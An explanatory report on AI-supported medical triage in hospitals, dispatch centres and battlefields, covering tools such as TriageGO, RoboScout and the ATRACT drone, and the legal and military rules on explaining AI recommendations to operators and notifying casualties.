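# Explaining AI-supported medical triage to operators and casualties

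## Triage, the AI tools that support it, and who needs to understand them

Medical triage sorts injured and sick people by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it when patients arrive at the hospital, dispatchers over the telephone, and medics at crash sites and on battlefields. In AI-supported triage, software uses measurements, pictures or speech to make a recommendation about how urgent a case is, and a human decides what to do with it.

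Both the operator and the casualty have reason to want an explanation of the software's recommendation. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and acts on it, such as a medic, triage nurse, dispatcher or drone operator. The casualty is the injured or sick person whose priority for treatment is being decided, whether a soldier, civilian, caller or hospital patient. Their needs differ because the operator has to decide, sometimes in seconds, whether to follow the software, while the casualty is affected by the result and may not even know that software played a part.

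### Sorting people by hand

An ambulance crew normally treats the person in front of it, but two medics can't work that way with thirty casualties. According to StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference work, the aim then becomes the greatest good for the greatest number, and crews give very little treatment while they sort casualties, which goes against their normal protocols. A medic may have to walk past a man screaming over a broken leg to check on someone who is silent.

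Each check ends with the casualty in a triage category, usually shown by a coloured tag that later rescuers read and act on. The definitions below follow CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a US government guidance page.

| Category | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Green | Relatively minor injuries, unlikely to get worse over days; the casualty may be able to help with their own care |
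| Delayed | Yellow | Serious and possibly life-threatening injuries, but the casualty should hold for several hours |
| Immediate | Red | The casualty needs medical attention within minutes (60 at most) to survive, and treatment can help |
| Expectant | Black | Survival is unlikely given the injuries, the care available, or both; the casualty should get pain relief and palliative care |

START stands for simple triage and rapid treatment. Staff at a California hospital and a fire department developed it in 1983 for rescuers with basic first-aid skills, and StatPearls calls it the most widely used system for mass-casualty incidents in the United States. It goes like this:

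1. The rescuer tells everyone who can walk to go to a marked spot. Those who go are minor.
2. The rescuer checks whether each remaining casualty is breathing, and opens the airway of anyone who isn't. A casualty who still doesn't breathe is expectant. One who starts breathing is immediate.
3. A casualty who breathes more than 30 times a minute is immediate.
4. The rescuer feels for a pulse at the wrist, or presses on a fingernail and watches the colour come back. If there is no pulse, or the colour takes more than two seconds, the casualty is immediate.
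5. The rescuer gives a simple command. A casualty who can't follow it is immediate.
6. Everyone else is delayed.

Suppose a woman can't stand, breathes 24 times a minute and has a pulse at the wrist, but only stares when the medic asks her to squeeze a finger. She gets a red tag. The explanation is one sentence long, anyone present can check it, and it is certain to be the real reason because the medic used nothing else. With most AI tools, the explanation is longer, harder to check or less certain to be the real reason.

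START puts some casualties in the wrong category. Over-triage means giving a casualty too urgent a category, which uses up help that someone else needed, and under-triage means giving one that isn't urgent enough. A person shot in the chest may still be able to walk, and START groups them with the minor cases. A paramedic who manages ambulance operations calls this "a big miss" in Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised*. SALT, a rival protocol, uses walking and waving only to decide whom to examine first, and its rescuers stop heavy bleeding or open an airway before they assign a tag. StatPearls finds limited data to support one system over another. The protocol may also matter less than the provider's experience. ASPR TRACIE, a US government information service on disaster medicine, reports that experienced providers using their own clinical skill triage best, and that START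 and SALT mainly help people who don't routinely sort trauma patients.

A category can also go out of date. Casualties deteriorate or recover, so medics re-triage them, and many tags have fold-over tabs for this. The black tag, START's lowest category, also depends on how many medics and ambulances are available, although none of START's steps involves counting them. EMS1, a trade site for ambulance crews, describes a black-tagged casualty who may get immediate care after all if many medical providers arrive a few minutes later. The explanation "You are expectant because you are not breathing" therefore leaves out half of the reason, which is that nobody is free to breathe for the casualty.

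### Where the software comes in

AI triage tools have the most information in emergency departments. A triage nurse has a few minutes with each patient, can ask questions and take a blood pressure, and can often see years of records. Nearly all patients will eventually see a clinician, so the nurse mostly decides the order in which they are seen. The AI tool TriageGO, which originated at Johns Hopkins University, takes the patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical history from the electronic record and proposes one of five urgency levels, which the nurse can accept or change.

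A dispatcher cannot see the patient and has to rely on a caller, who is often a frightened bystander. Ambulances are scarce, and the dispatcher has to commit one within a minute or two. The Danish company Corti built software that listens to the call as it happens and alerts the dispatcher when the conversation suggests a cardiac arrest. Copenhagen's emergency service tried it on live calls as early as 2018. A warning about one condition is narrower than a triage category, but it can change who gets the first ambulance.

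In a disaster, there may be dozens of casualties, scattered or trapped, and the medics don't know how many there are or where they are. RoboScout, a system from the University of Maryland, sends drones and four-legged robots ahead of the medics. In November 2026 it won the final of a three-year triage competition organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026), the machines use colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones to look for bleeding, amputation and breathing trouble, and to measure heart rate, breathing rate and alertness. The medics get a map on a tablet with a coloured pin for each casualty.

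Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, followed a medic, James Martin, through a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles with about two dozen casualties. The robots had a ten-minute head start. Martin stood on the sideline, watched pins appear, and read out findings such as haemorrhage and respiratory distress. He and his partner divided the first two casualties by number before seeing either of them, so the recommendation had already shaped the rescue. In Tucker's account, a black pin means dead, whereas CHEMM's black category includes people who are still alive and should get pain relief, so an operator who confuses the two could leave a dying person without it.

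UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, a Polish-language summary of reporting by Ars Technica, says that the medics and robots found every casualty the organisers had placed, while medics working alone found about half. The team also identified three casualties who seemed stable at first but were bleeding internally. These results are encouraging, but the detection rate doesn't show how often the pin had the right colour. The team steered its machines by hand for almost 40% of each run. DARPA's programme manager cautioned that the competitors had trained their models mostly in simulated conditions and still had to check them against data from real trauma patients.

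Lack of data from real emergencies is a problem throughout the field. *Bridging Data Gaps in Emergency Care* (NIGHTINGALE Consortium and Caviglia) describes a European project to build a triage toolkit for disasters. The project's engineers found so little data from real incidents that they used hospital records instead. Crews who are busy saving lives don't fill in forms, and even when a monitor is running in the ambulance, typically nobody stores the readings. Hospital records can be a misleading basis for a model meant for the roadside. They may not even show whether a patient was receiving oxygen when someone took the reading. The consortium judged in 2025 that AI for emergency departments had shown promise, but that most research on prehospital AI was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

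On the battlefield, an enemy may also be shooting at the medic, jamming the radio link or both. The US Army has been trying sensors that soldiers attach to the casualty. Hepburn's *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* gives the Army's own account of a prize challenge that drew 198 submissions. Six vendors took their devices to an exercise in Poland in May 2026, where combat medics applied them at the point of injury and moved casualties through successive treatment points. The devices use the body's signals to give real-time alerts about problems that are hard to spot early, such as internal bleeding. The Army wanted devices for both medical and non-medical soldiers, which complicates any explanation because a rifleman may not understand a reason that satisfies a trauma nurse.

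### One casualty and four kinds of telling

Discussions of AI in medicine tend to conflate transparency, explainability, notice and consent, but a single casualty is enough to show how they differ. In Tucker's account, one of the robot dogs walks up to a bloodied role player, asks for arm movement to test mobility, takes pictures and leaves, saying "I need to assess others. A medic will be here soon." In a hypothetical version of this scene, the injuries are real and a red pin appears on the medic's tablet.

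Transparency means disclosing what the system is, what data it uses, how well it performs and where it fails. The programme manager's caution about simulated training data is an example. It would be true even if the robots had not been used that day, and it does not explain this particular pin.

Explainability is a system's ability to give reasons for a particular output in terms the recipient can understand. In triage, an explanation might be "red, because of fast breathing and heavy bleeding from the thigh". Martin's tablet showed findings of this sort. It is hard to tell whether such findings produced the colour or merely appear beside it, a question that doesn't arise with START. RoboScout's leader, Derek Paley, told Herschbach that the system makes deductions about "both observable and unobservable health states", and a medic can't check an unobservable state by looking.

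Notice means telling a person that AI is involved in a decision about them. The casualty in the example can see that a machine is taking pictures, but the dog's reported words don't mention that software will propose a place in the queue. One more sentence would give the casualty that notice without explaining the proposal or asking for permission.

Consent only counts if the casualty can refuse, and an unconscious casualty can't consent. A conscious casualty who refuses the robot still needs triage, so a person has to check them instead of sending them to the back of the queue.

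A system can supply one of these without the others, and operators can miss out as easily as casualties. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a trial that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran with DARPA at two military sites in October 2025. Participants reviewed the triage decisions of a "medic" and said whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it. They could inspect the decisions, but they learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI, which the researchers had matched or deliberately mismatched to each participant's own priorities. Withholding notice makes sense in an experiment about trust, since the label would probably have changed the answers, but it would be hard to defend in a working system.

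### The ATRACT project and its checklist

The British drone project ATRACT (A Trustworthy Robotic Autonomous system to support Casualty Triage) has tried to set out what explanations operators and casualties should get. Edge Hill University leads it with Loughborough, Brighton and Portsmouth. The trade outlet Army Technology puts its public funding at over £850,000, with completion due in 2026. The project was motivated partly by the war in Ukraine, where cheap shoulder-launched missiles have made it dangerous to collect the wounded by helicopter, so more depends on what a medic on the ground can do in the first ten minutes.

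*ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a drone films casualties from above while sensors on their bodies record heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement. Software combines the two streams, sorts each person's injury as low, mild or severe, and uses heat maps to explain the result. The medic makes the final decision and must go from injury severity to a triage category without the software's help. A severely injured soldier may be immediate or expectant, depending on whether treatment can still help and who is there to give it. The tests so far used healthy cadets who acted out injuries such as limping or collapsing, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that the system is still limited for battlefield use.

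Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) published the ethics work separately in a position paper, *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, which appeared online in February 2026 while development was still under way. Its appendix is the *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist* by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, which starts from the UK Ministry of Defence's five principles for AI (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, reliability) and adds beneficence, justice and non-maleficence. Developers fill in a short form with yes, no, partial or not applicable, and then a long one with enough detail for an audit.

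Under the heading of human autonomy stand four demands that apply whenever the system provides information that affects people:

- Protocols must ensure that operators and casualties understand that AI is involved in the decision.
- The design must make it possible to explain how and why the system produced a recommendation.
- People must be able to appeal the result, by repeating the triage process and updating the casualty's status.
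- Human operators must keep meaningful control and final oversight.

The four depend on each other. People won't ask for the reasons behind a recommendation unless they know there was one. Without reasons, it is hard to tell which results deserve an appeal, and an appeal can't succeed unless a human has the power to change the result. That person also needs the reasons. A medic who can overrule the drone but doesn't know why it rated a soldier as mild has little to go on except a general opinion of drones.

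Both demands become vague when one tries to implement them. The first requires people to understand that AI took part, which is more than being told, and those people include casualties, some of whom will be unconscious. The second doesn't say who should receive the explanation. Elsewhere in the checklist, Lee and colleagues say that users and external parties such as auditors should be able to follow the system's reasoning, but they never mention casualties there. A wounded soldier is therefore supposed to understand that AI took part, but may have no claim to an explanation of why it rated him as it did.

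The third is an unusual kind of appeal because it means re-triage, not review by a different judge. If the drone repeats its assessment with the same model and similar pictures, it will probably give the same answer. A useful repeat needs new measurements or a human who examines the casualty afresh. A medic can obviously ask for re-triage, but the wording makes it less clear whether a casualty can.

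Lee and colleagues give the fourth the most support. They want a way for medics to override the system or reject its information, defined levels of autonomy, training in how to judge its outputs, and instructions that guard against over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). They also state that the human operator is responsible for ultimate legal and ethical judgements. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what meaningful control requires, and an override button alone may not provide it. For example, a medic under fire with four casualties may never have time to press it.

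Consent receives little attention in this work. The cadets, as research volunteers, gave written consent before the drone filmed them, but the checklist does not specify whether real casualties must consent. Under one data protection item, developers should obtain consent "where relevant" and record it when required, but the item does not define either condition. Under another item, they should consider "if or how consent factors into" the system and military triage protocols.

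The checklist is not law. Lee and colleagues wrote it for their own project, invite others to adapt it, and state that it is neither final nor legal advice. Binding duties come from legislation and military policy, and they don't correspond exactly to these four demands. A developer could meet every item on the checklist with a drone that shows the medic a paragraph of text or a single coloured dot, because the checklist doesn't specify a format, a time limit or a score for how well the medic understood.

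## Which laws and military rules require an explanation or a notice

No single law governs AI-supported triage. A dispatch centre in Lyon, an emergency department in Houston and a British army medical unit could run the same software and still owe different things to the people who use it and the people it sorts. Four questions settle most of the differences, and it saves work to take them in this order:

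1. Does anyone use the tool outside the armed forces? If not, most civilian AI law falls away, and the Geneva Conventions and the forces' own policies matter instead.
2. In which country do people use it? The EU has an AI statute that names triage. Britain relies mainly on data protection law, and the United States on medical device law and a few state statutes.
3. Is the software a medical device? If it is, the manufacturer usually owes the operator more information, and in the EU the deadline may be different.
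4. Does a person make the decision, or does the software? Software that decides alone triggers data protection rights that purely advisory software may not.

Most of these laws and military rules require someone to give operators enough information to interpret an AI recommendation. But casualties only sometimes have a right to a notice, and less often to an explanation. Of the rules on notice, only a Texas statute states what happens in an emergency.

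### Whether the EU AI Act covers the tool

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the changes of July 2026 kept this exclusion. A version of ATRACT's drone that only soldiers used would therefore fall outside the Act, even in a French or Polish unit. But under recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, a military system comes into scope when somebody uses it for civilian or humanitarian purposes, even temporarily. An army that lent its triage drones to an earthquake rescue would have to comply from then on, so it would be better to have the instructions for use written beforehand.

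For civilian tools, nearly every relevant duty depends on whether the law classes the system as "high-risk". This class is not a judgment of quality, and companies may sell high-risk systems that meet the requirements. A triage tool can fall into the class in two ways.

One way a system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 5(d), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch ambulances, police or firefighters or set their dispatch priority, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Software that warns a dispatcher of a cardiac arrest, like Corti's, arguably classifies an emergency call. Software that proposes one of five urgency levels when a patient arrives at hospital is a triage system on any ordinary reading.

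An AI system also counts as high-risk through product law if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation usually requires such an assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A sensor that detects internal bleeding could therefore be high-risk as a device without being a triage system under Annex III. This distinction matters to casualties because the AI Act's general duty to notify them and its right to an explanation apply only to Annex III systems.

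The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that putting a human in the loop does not take a product out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the product's intended purpose, which adding a person doesn't change. Annex III systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work are exempt, and the type of human involvement can help to show that a tool is of this kind. However, a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including health, so a tool that estimates how sick an identifiable patient is will probably not qualify. Software that only transcribes a call for the dispatcher is more likely to qualify.

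Even if the product is split into parts, the European Commission would judge them together when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Its guidelines, published as a draft on 19 May 2026, are good evidence of how regulators will read the Act, but they are not law.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk medical devices from 2 August 2028. Some triage tools fall into both categories. Their manufacturers follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the regulation sets no separate date for these tools, so a cautious buyer would plan for December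 2027.

If the first unit of a model goes on sale before the deadline, the manufacturer can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. If a private hospital buys an older triage tool in 2028, the Act may not require the manufacturer to disclose even the tool's accuracy. The hospital can demand such information in the purchase contract, and probably should.

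### What operators get under the AI Act

The Act uses "operator" for companies and institutions, not for the nurse who reads the screen. The company that develops the system is the "provider", and the hospital or ambulance service that uses it is the "deployer". The nurse receives information through both.

Article 13 sets out the provider's part. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with clear instructions. These have to include:

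- the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy, and known circumstances that can change it
- foreseeable situations in which use of the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate
- information that helps deployers interpret the output and, where applicable, the system's technical ability to explain it
- the measures for human oversight

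Most of what Article 13 requires is transparency rather than explanation. A nurse who reads that a tool is less accurate for small children still doesn't know why it put a particular child at level 3. The item about explaining outputs applies only "where applicable", so a provider whose tool has no explanation function can presumably leave it out. Article 13 does require that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it doesn't prescribe a technique, such as a heat map or a list of factors. A tool that shows only a coloured pin might not meet this requirement, at least if the medic can't find out what led to the colour.

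Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so it is arguable how far they apply when a medic has twenty seconds per casualty.

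Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that let nurses change the software's urgency level only with a doctor's signature would have trouble showing that the nurses had the authority to oversee it, even if they understood the software perfectly.

Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace if those workers will be "subject to" it. That phrase fits software that monitors staff better than software that advises them, but a triage tool that records how often each nurse overrides it does both to some degree. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them.

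All of these duties take effect when the high-risk rules do. Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, but the July 2026 amendment weakened it. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A dispatcher in 2026 can therefore expect some training, but can't yet rely on Article 13 for details about the tool they use.

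Medical devices may also face fewer requirements. The Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to them where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. Those limits could cover Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital's own duties would stay in place.

### What casualties get under the AI Act

Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or assist in making them, to inform those people that they are subject to the use of the system. The words "assist in making" extend this duty to tools that only advise. Deployers don't have to give reasons under this paragraph, and it has no emergency exception. It also doesn't set a deadline or mention people who are unconscious. If a hospital waited until the next morning to tell such a patient, it could reasonably argue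 that it had complied, but the text doesn't confirm this.

Before first using an Annex III system, public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess how it could affect fundamental rights. The assessment must cover the groups likely to be affected, the arrangements for human oversight and how people can complain. It forces a hospital to consider who would answer a casualty who asked for an explanation, but it doesn't give the individual casualty one.

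Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary of the amendment, says that the transparency obligations in Article 50 apply from 2 August 2026, even though other obligations were postponed. Providers must design AI that interacts directly with people so that those people learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. This is not required where that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but there is no exception for medical emergencies.

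A voice bot that answered overflow calls for an ambulance service would need such a notice today. Software that silently listens while a human dispatcher talks probably wouldn't, because the caller never interacts with it. The robot dogs in the DARPA exercise would be a harder case if somebody used them in Europe. They are obviously machines, but a bleeding person might not be able to tell whether the voice is AI or a rescuer speaking through a loudspeaker, particularly since people steered the robots by hand for much of each run.

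Article 86 goes beyond notice. It gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when four things are true:

1. The deployer took a decision about them.
2. The decision was based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III (other than critical infrastructure).
3. It had legal or similarly significant effects.
4. They consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

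The deployer must then clearly explain the AI's role in the decision-making process and the main elements of the decision. For example, a man with a ruptured spleen who waited four hours as a low-priority case could ask his hospital whether the software had proposed that priority, whether the nurse had changed it, and what the decision was based on. He wouldn't have to prove that the software decided alone. He might not get an account of the model's inner workings, because the right concerns the decision and the AI's part in it. He also couldn't use the right to get treated sooner, because it applies to decisions already made.

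The start date of this right is unclear. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were postponed. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that go on the market before the deadline, as described above. A casualty therefore seems unlikely to be able to enforce Article 86 before December 2027, and it could take longer with an older tool.

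### Data protection and decisions without a human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, regardless of the software's risk class. The organisation that controls the personal data, usually the hospital or ambulance service, must tell people what it does with it. Article 13 covers data that comes from the person, such as a blood pressure reading, and requires the information at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as old records or a bystander's account of a collapse. It generally allows up to a month, and excuses the organisation if informing the person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Article 15 lets people ask for the information themselves, and the organisation normally has a month to answer.

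In an emergency, a hospital can process health data without consent to protect the life of someone who is unable to consent. Article 13 has no matching exception for the notice, so the hospital should still notify the casualty.

The duty to explain is narrower than the duty to inform. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences, at least where Article 22 applies. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and European regulators include decisions about access to health services as an example. An organisation may base such decisions on health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. The need to save a life is not a separate legal ground. If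 software sent the only ambulance to one casualty rather than another without human review, the service would need such a law, because it could hardly get explicit consent from everyone waiting.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for a service to avoid Article 22 by having a person click "accept". The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) concerned a German credit agency that calculated scores lenders used when they decided on loans. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a triage recommendation might itself be an automated decision if nurses almost always follow it.

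The analogy has limits. The Court was worried about a gap in protection, because the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency denied having made a decision. A hospital that runs its own tool and answers for the result leaves less of a gap. Nurses may also often agree with the software because both are right, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether they examined the patient first. Still, a hospital that relies on its nurses' involvement to stay outside Article 22 should be able to show that the nurses contribute to the decision.

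The Court has described what a good explanation looks like when Article 22 does apply. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing the algorithm or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to state how far different personal data would have changed the result. In triage, that would be a counterfactual explanation such as "with an oxygen level of 95% instead of 89%, the software would have put you in the next category down".

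The words "actually applied" require the explanation to match the software's calculation, so a plausible account that the software composes afterwards is not enough. A company that claims trade secrets must still show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act relaxed the limits on solely automated decisions for ordinary data but largely kept them for health data, so most automated triage would still need explicit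 consent or a legal basis in the substantial public interest.

If a significant decision is made without meaningful human involvement, the British controller must give the person information about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply when a nurse actually makes the decision, and Britain has no equivalent of Article 86. A British casualty therefore has a weaker claim to an explanation of advisory software than an EU casualty will have once the high-risk rules start. The two EU rulings don't bind British courts, but judges may take them into account.

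### American rules on devices and disclosure

The United States comes at explanations from a different direction. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device at all, and its maker avoids device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on where the line runs. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

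1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient or other medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

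Criterion 4 in effect rewards explanation. According to CITI Program, a provider of research training, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state in plain language who it is for, which inputs it needs and how good they must be, how the developers built and validated it, whether the data represent the intended patients, and its known limitations. The output should also flag missing or unusual inputs for the individual patient.

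Manufacturers of triage software usually can't expect to avoid device regulation by explaining how it reaches its recommendations. The FDA's view, as CITI Program summarises it, is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails Criterion 4 because clinicians don't have time to review the basis. This seems true of emergencies, where even a completely faithful explanation wouldn't meet the criterion if the medic had no time to read it.

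The January 2026 revision didn't change this outcome. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the FDA moved the point about time-critical decisions from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 and left its overall approach unchanged. The FDA also left "time-critical" undefined. A warning of cardiac arrest during a call surely qualifies, but choosing between the two least urgent levels in a quiet emergency department may not, although the same product would normally handle both tasks.

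National Law Review, a legal news site, adds that the FDA will weigh the level of automation as well as the time pressure. It also reports that at least one passage still places the limit under Criterion 3, possibly by mistake. The version the FDA issued on 29 January replaced one of 6 January, so readers should check the date on their copy.

Much triage technology would fail to qualify for the exclusion before Criterion 4 is considered. RoboScout analyses camera and radar data, and the Army's wearable sensors analyse signals from the body, which conflicts with Criterion 1. The exclusion also covers only software for health care professionals, so it doesn't apply to a product meant for a rifleman or a casualty's relative. Products that count as devices are still allowed, but the manufacturer has to meet the FDA's rules on safety, effectiveness and labelling, which give operators information.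 Neither these rules nor the guidance requires anyone to tell the casualty that AI took part.

Another federal rule, known as HTI-1, required developers of certified electronic health record systems to let users see "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supply, such as the purpose, training data and validation results. The health department's technology office finalised the rule in late 2023, and this requirement took effect in January 2025. It too provides transparency about the tool, not an explanation of a particular patient's score. In December 2025 the office proposed dropping the requirement as part of a deregulation package called HTI-5. A hospital that relies on these attributes should check whether the office has finalised the change, and write them into its contract if it wants to be sure of them.

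State law governs notice to patients, and Texas has the clearest rule on emergencies. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code in force since 1 January 2026, applies when AI is used in relation to a health care service or treatment. The provider must give the patient or their personal representative a disclosure no later than the date the service starts or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. An ambulance crew can therefore treat the casualty first, but the provider must still give the disclosure.

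The required notice fits triage badly because it must state that the consumer "is interacting with" an AI system, while a patient whose nurse consults TriageGO is interacting with a nurse. Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as arising when the patient interacts with AI. TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, from a malpractice insurer, describes it as a duty to inform patients when AI is used in their treatment. The insurer's reading is closer to the opening words of the clause and is safer to follow. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language. The statute allows a hyperlink, but this is of little use to a patient on a stretcher.

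Enforcement is mild. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and must first give the provider 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation that could have been fixed to $200,000 for one that couldn't. Licensing agencies can impose follow-up sanctions. Patients can file a complaint but can't sue under the chapter.

A second Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, has been in force since September 2025. It requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review the records the AI creates and disclose its use to their patients. The law has no emergency clause like the one above. The Texas Medical Association puts the penalties at $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, depending partly on intent. It is debatable whether a triage category is a diagnosis, since a nurse can rate someone as urgent without knowing what is wrong. A tool's warning of likely sepsis or internal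 bleeding is much closer to a diagnosis.

### Rules for armed forces

International law limited the reasons for military triage decisions long before software was used to support them. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, including those of the enemy. It prohibits adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions and similar criteria, and allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first. For the states that have joined it, Additional Protocol I of 1977 extends the ban on non-medical distinctions to wounded civilians.

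The article gives nobody a right to an explanation or a notice, but it limits the reasons that a true explanation may contain. Heavy bleeding is a lawful reason to class a casualty as "immediate", but being an officer is not. Nor is being an enemy a lawful reason to class a casualty as "delayed". An expectant category can be lawful because a poor chance of survival is a medical reason. Treating the lightly wounded first so that they can return to the fight is hard to reconcile with the rule, unless their injuries are also the most urgent.

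AI can break this rule without anyone intending it. A model trained on drone footage of one army's own soldiers might read injuries less accurately under an unfamiliar uniform and keep rating enemy casualties as mild. The order of treatment would then depend partly on nationality. A heat map that highlighted the uniform instead of the wound would be a warning sign, which is a good reason to want explanations in military triage even where no treaty requires them. One heat map that highlighted the wound wouldn't prove that the model is fair. To show that, the army would have to compare error rates across groups of casualties.

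Duties to make the software understandable come from policy. The British Ministry of Defence published its five AI principles in June 2022. The principle of understanding requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and the design must explicitly include the means for this. A training course added after delivery would not be enough on its own. The principle of responsibility requires the ministry to establish clearly which humans are responsible for a system and how they control it.

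JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence, turns the principles into instructions for the teams that buy, build and use such systems. It requires each part of the defence organisation to have a senior officer accountable for responsible AI. The directive covers AI across defence, so it applies to medical drones as well as weapons. Its requirements are to be proportionate to the risk, which supports stricter requirements for triage, where an error can kill.

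NATO's members adopted six principles for AI in October 2021 and kept them when they revised their AI strategy in 2024. One of them, explainability and traceability, is that AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures, and through verification by NATO or the member states. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct afterwards what led to a decision. Like the British text, the principle leaves those who apply it to decide what "appropriately" means. A system could satisfy the principle for a commander who reads a log a week later but not for a medic who looks at a tablet for three seconds, because the two need very different information.

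Neither policy requires anyone to tell casualties that AI is involved, so the ATRACT checklist goes further than the rules it builds on. Data protection law could fill some of this gap in military hospitals, but Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 exempts defence where necessary. The two policies also bind people through the chain of command, so a wounded soldier who never received an explanation can complain to the army but would have difficulty enforcing a principle in court.

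### Duties towards operators and casualties

| Rule | Towards operators | Towards casualties | Applies from | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Interpretable output, instructions, training, power to override | Notice, for Annex III systems only | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (medical devices) | No exception |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | None specific to triage | Notice when AI interacts with them directly, unless obvious | 2 August 2026 | No medical exception |
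| EU AI Act, Article 86 | None | Explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | Unclear; probably with the Annex III rules | No exception |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | None specific to triage | Information about data use; the logic involved if the decision is solely automated | 2018 | No exception for data collected from the casualty |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None | Limits on solely automated decisions, with safeguards | 2018 | Saving a life is not a separate ground |
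| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | None | Information, comment, human intervention and challenge if no human was meaningfully involved | February 2026 | No general exception |
| FDA guidance on decision support | A reviewable basis, if the software is to avoid device regulation | None | January 2026 | Time-critical software generally counts as a device |
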